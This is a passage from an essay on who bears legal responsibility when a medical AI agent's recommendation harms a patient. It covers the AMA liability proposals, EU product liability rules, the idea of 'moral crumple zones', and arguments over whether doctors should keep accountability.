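The doctor bears some responsibility, but less than under present law. Dividing responsibility this way is harder than it looks, because a court would have to assign a percentage to each row.

In November, Bettelheim reports, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to answer for the product's harmful errors.

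Whether the shield applies depends on who defines "as intended". A developer can write in its instructions that the clinician must verify every input, and a developer that wants the federal exemption has a strong reason to expect clinicians to check the basis of the advice. Under such instructions, the doctor who approved 20 mg without opening the record would have misused the product and would not be shielded. If the law ignored the instructions, a doctor could approve drafts unread and still be protected. A workable version of the shield would have to specify which checks a doctor must make, such as confirming the date of the latest kidney result, and which ones the developer can't assign to the doctor.

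The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the AMA's view of who is in charge. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports an AMA policy that medical AI must be used at the direction of the treating physician. If doctors direct the tool, patients can reasonably expect them to answer for how they use it. The AMA could reply that a doctor can have authority over a decision without being able to see what went into it. Former AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld made a similar point in an interview with TechNation, arguing that the developer or the buyer is often best placed to fix a problem, so putting all the liability on the end user "seems misguided."

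Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will control agents and be responsible for them. At a *Newsweek* conference in New York that Tanner covered, Anderson said that health care providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because customers have trouble finding flaws in an opaque system.

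Developers have a reasonable case too. They never meet or weigh the patient, and they can't make a hospital connect its laboratory feed properly. A customer may change the prompts, switch off warnings or use the agent for patients it was never tested on. Doctors already have licences, training and malpractice insurance, and a company that had to insure every patient in the country might leave the market or charge more than rural clinics can pay. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, also opposes post-sale monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. These arguments are weakest for a mistake like the old creatinine result, which the developer could have prevented for every customer at once.

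Lawyers for patients have more reason to worry that an injured patient will have nobody left to sue. This may happen if a law protects the doctor, and the contract or a court's view of software protects the developer. They would therefore want any law that protects doctors to come with a clear right to sue developers, access to the agent's logs, and insurance that can pay. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle one of the questions that developers now raise in their defence. The AMA's proposal includes mandatory insurance, but that doesn't help a patient who can't prove a claim.

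### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and replaces 1985 rules that didn't mention software.

If the man had bled in Lyon after taking a dose recommended by such a product, he would have to prove that the agent was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that ignored last week's kidney result would probably be defective.

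The directive also makes the claim easier to prove. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided he shows that they are likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. He might still struggle to show that the extra drug probably caused his bleed, given the 41% estimate.

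The doctor's approval would not reduce what the developer owes the man. When a defect and another person's mistake cause the same damage, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for all of it, although it may be able to recover a share from the doctor or hospital under national law. The developer also could not rely on a contract that excludes its liability to him, so the Alabama developer's argument from its licence would be much weaker. The supplier of a defective language model can be liable alongside the developer, since the directive covers components. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

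The rules leave gaps. An agent on the market before the date stays under the old directive unless somebody later modifies it substantially. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may use this defense for a model's rarer failures. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper wasn't liable under the old directive for a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that its agent's draft is also information, but picking the wrong laboratory result looks more like a malfunction than like bad advice in print.

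The directive doesn't cover doctors' and hospitals' services, so claims against them depend on each country's own law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with those claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, required them to presume that a breach of duty caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient in Lyon will therefore find it easier to sue the agent's maker than to prove that the hospital supervised the agent badly.

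### Blame without control

Damages are only one way doctors answer for harm. Insurers must report malpractice payments made for American doctors to a national database, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. The doctor may also face a licensing board and will have to live with having hurt someone. For an exempt agent, no comparable consequences carry over from one hospital to the next.

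The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this imbalance in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. Elish points out that automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

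Suppose a hospital expects a doctor to review and approve 40 draft recommendations an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The doctor has time to check the date of a kidney result, so blaming them for missing last week's creatinine is fair, if harsh. But they don't have time to bring the patient in and weigh him. If the hospital's investigation concludes that "the physician failed to verify the patient's data", the hospital has held the doctor responsible for both the missed result and the unchecked weight, and has given itself no reason to change the schedule.

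People can misuse Elish's term to excuse overseers who really are careless. A doctor had control over a particular error only if they had access to the missing fact, enough time to look for it and the authority to reject the draft. A hospital that can't show all three shouldn't end its inquiry at the doctor's signature.

### Whether doctors must keep the responsibility

Some doctors think the profession should keep responsibility as AI improves. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argued this in an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but they see choosing treatment as different because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept,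 and that choice has no single correct answer.

Guidelines also rest on trials whose participants may differ from the patient being treated. Parsons and Rodman write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and that somebody must answer for the deviation. A clinician who will answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. Parsons and Rodman therefore define the clinician's lasting role as accountability, or "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They add that this ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome.

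The argument has some force for the anticoagulant patient. He forgets his morning tablets, so a doctor who knows him might choose rivaroxaban with dinner even though apixaban would otherwise look better. If he then bled, he could ask the doctor about that choice, and the doctor could explain it, admit that it went badly and change the plan.

A company can also answer for a decision. It can pay compensation, explain what its agent did, and correct the fault for every later patient, which no individual doctor can do. Airlines answer for crashes without making one person responsible for the risk of each flight. Parsons and Rodman's best reply is that patients want more than compensation and repairs from the person treating them. That is plausible when a decision means weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed, but less so for a routine renewal of a blood-pressure tablet, where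 many patients would happily give up a doctor's personal responsibility for a lower error rate.

A more serious difficulty is that a stake in the outcome can make decisions worse. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests to protect themselves. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the US military health system, where active-duty patients could not sue over care at military hospitals. Inpatient care was about 5% less intensive when patients couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to health. As the table from Price and colleagues shows, the law also discourages the departures from standard care that Parsons and Rodman want doctors to take responsibility for. Their argument therefore applies better to a doctor's relationship with a patient than to the threat of a lawsuit, and a less punitive system of accountability might suit it better.

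In the trial of management decisions with GPT-4, doctors who had the model did no better than the model alone, and g-AMIE's reviewers often made its choice of tests worse. If the same happened with real patients, keeping the decision with a doctor would harm some of them. Parsons and Rodman, who deny that treatment has a single correct answer, could object that graders compared those plans with an answer key. That is a fair criticism of the trials, but it shouldn't exempt doctors from all measurement. Researchers can count strokes and bleeds, ask patients a year later whether the treatment suited their lives, and compare doctors who decide with doctors who merely approve. Without results like those, the claim that accountable doctors choose better is a reasonable guess about human motivation.

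Patients might also object that the risk is theirs. Parsons and Rodman agree that the patient, not the computer, lives with the consequences, but that could equally be a reason to let the man decide for himself with an agent's help. Many patients would rather not decide alone, and a frightened person may need someone who will disagree with him. Still, part of the doctor's responsibility in this case is to make sure the man has made a real choice, without making it for him.

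Their condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision also rules out much of what hospitals might call human oversight. A doctor who approves 40 drafts an hour is legally accountable for all of them but has thought properly about only a few. To meet the condition, a hospital would have to send doctors fewer decisions, chosen because the patient's circumstances matter, and find another way to assign accountability for the rest.
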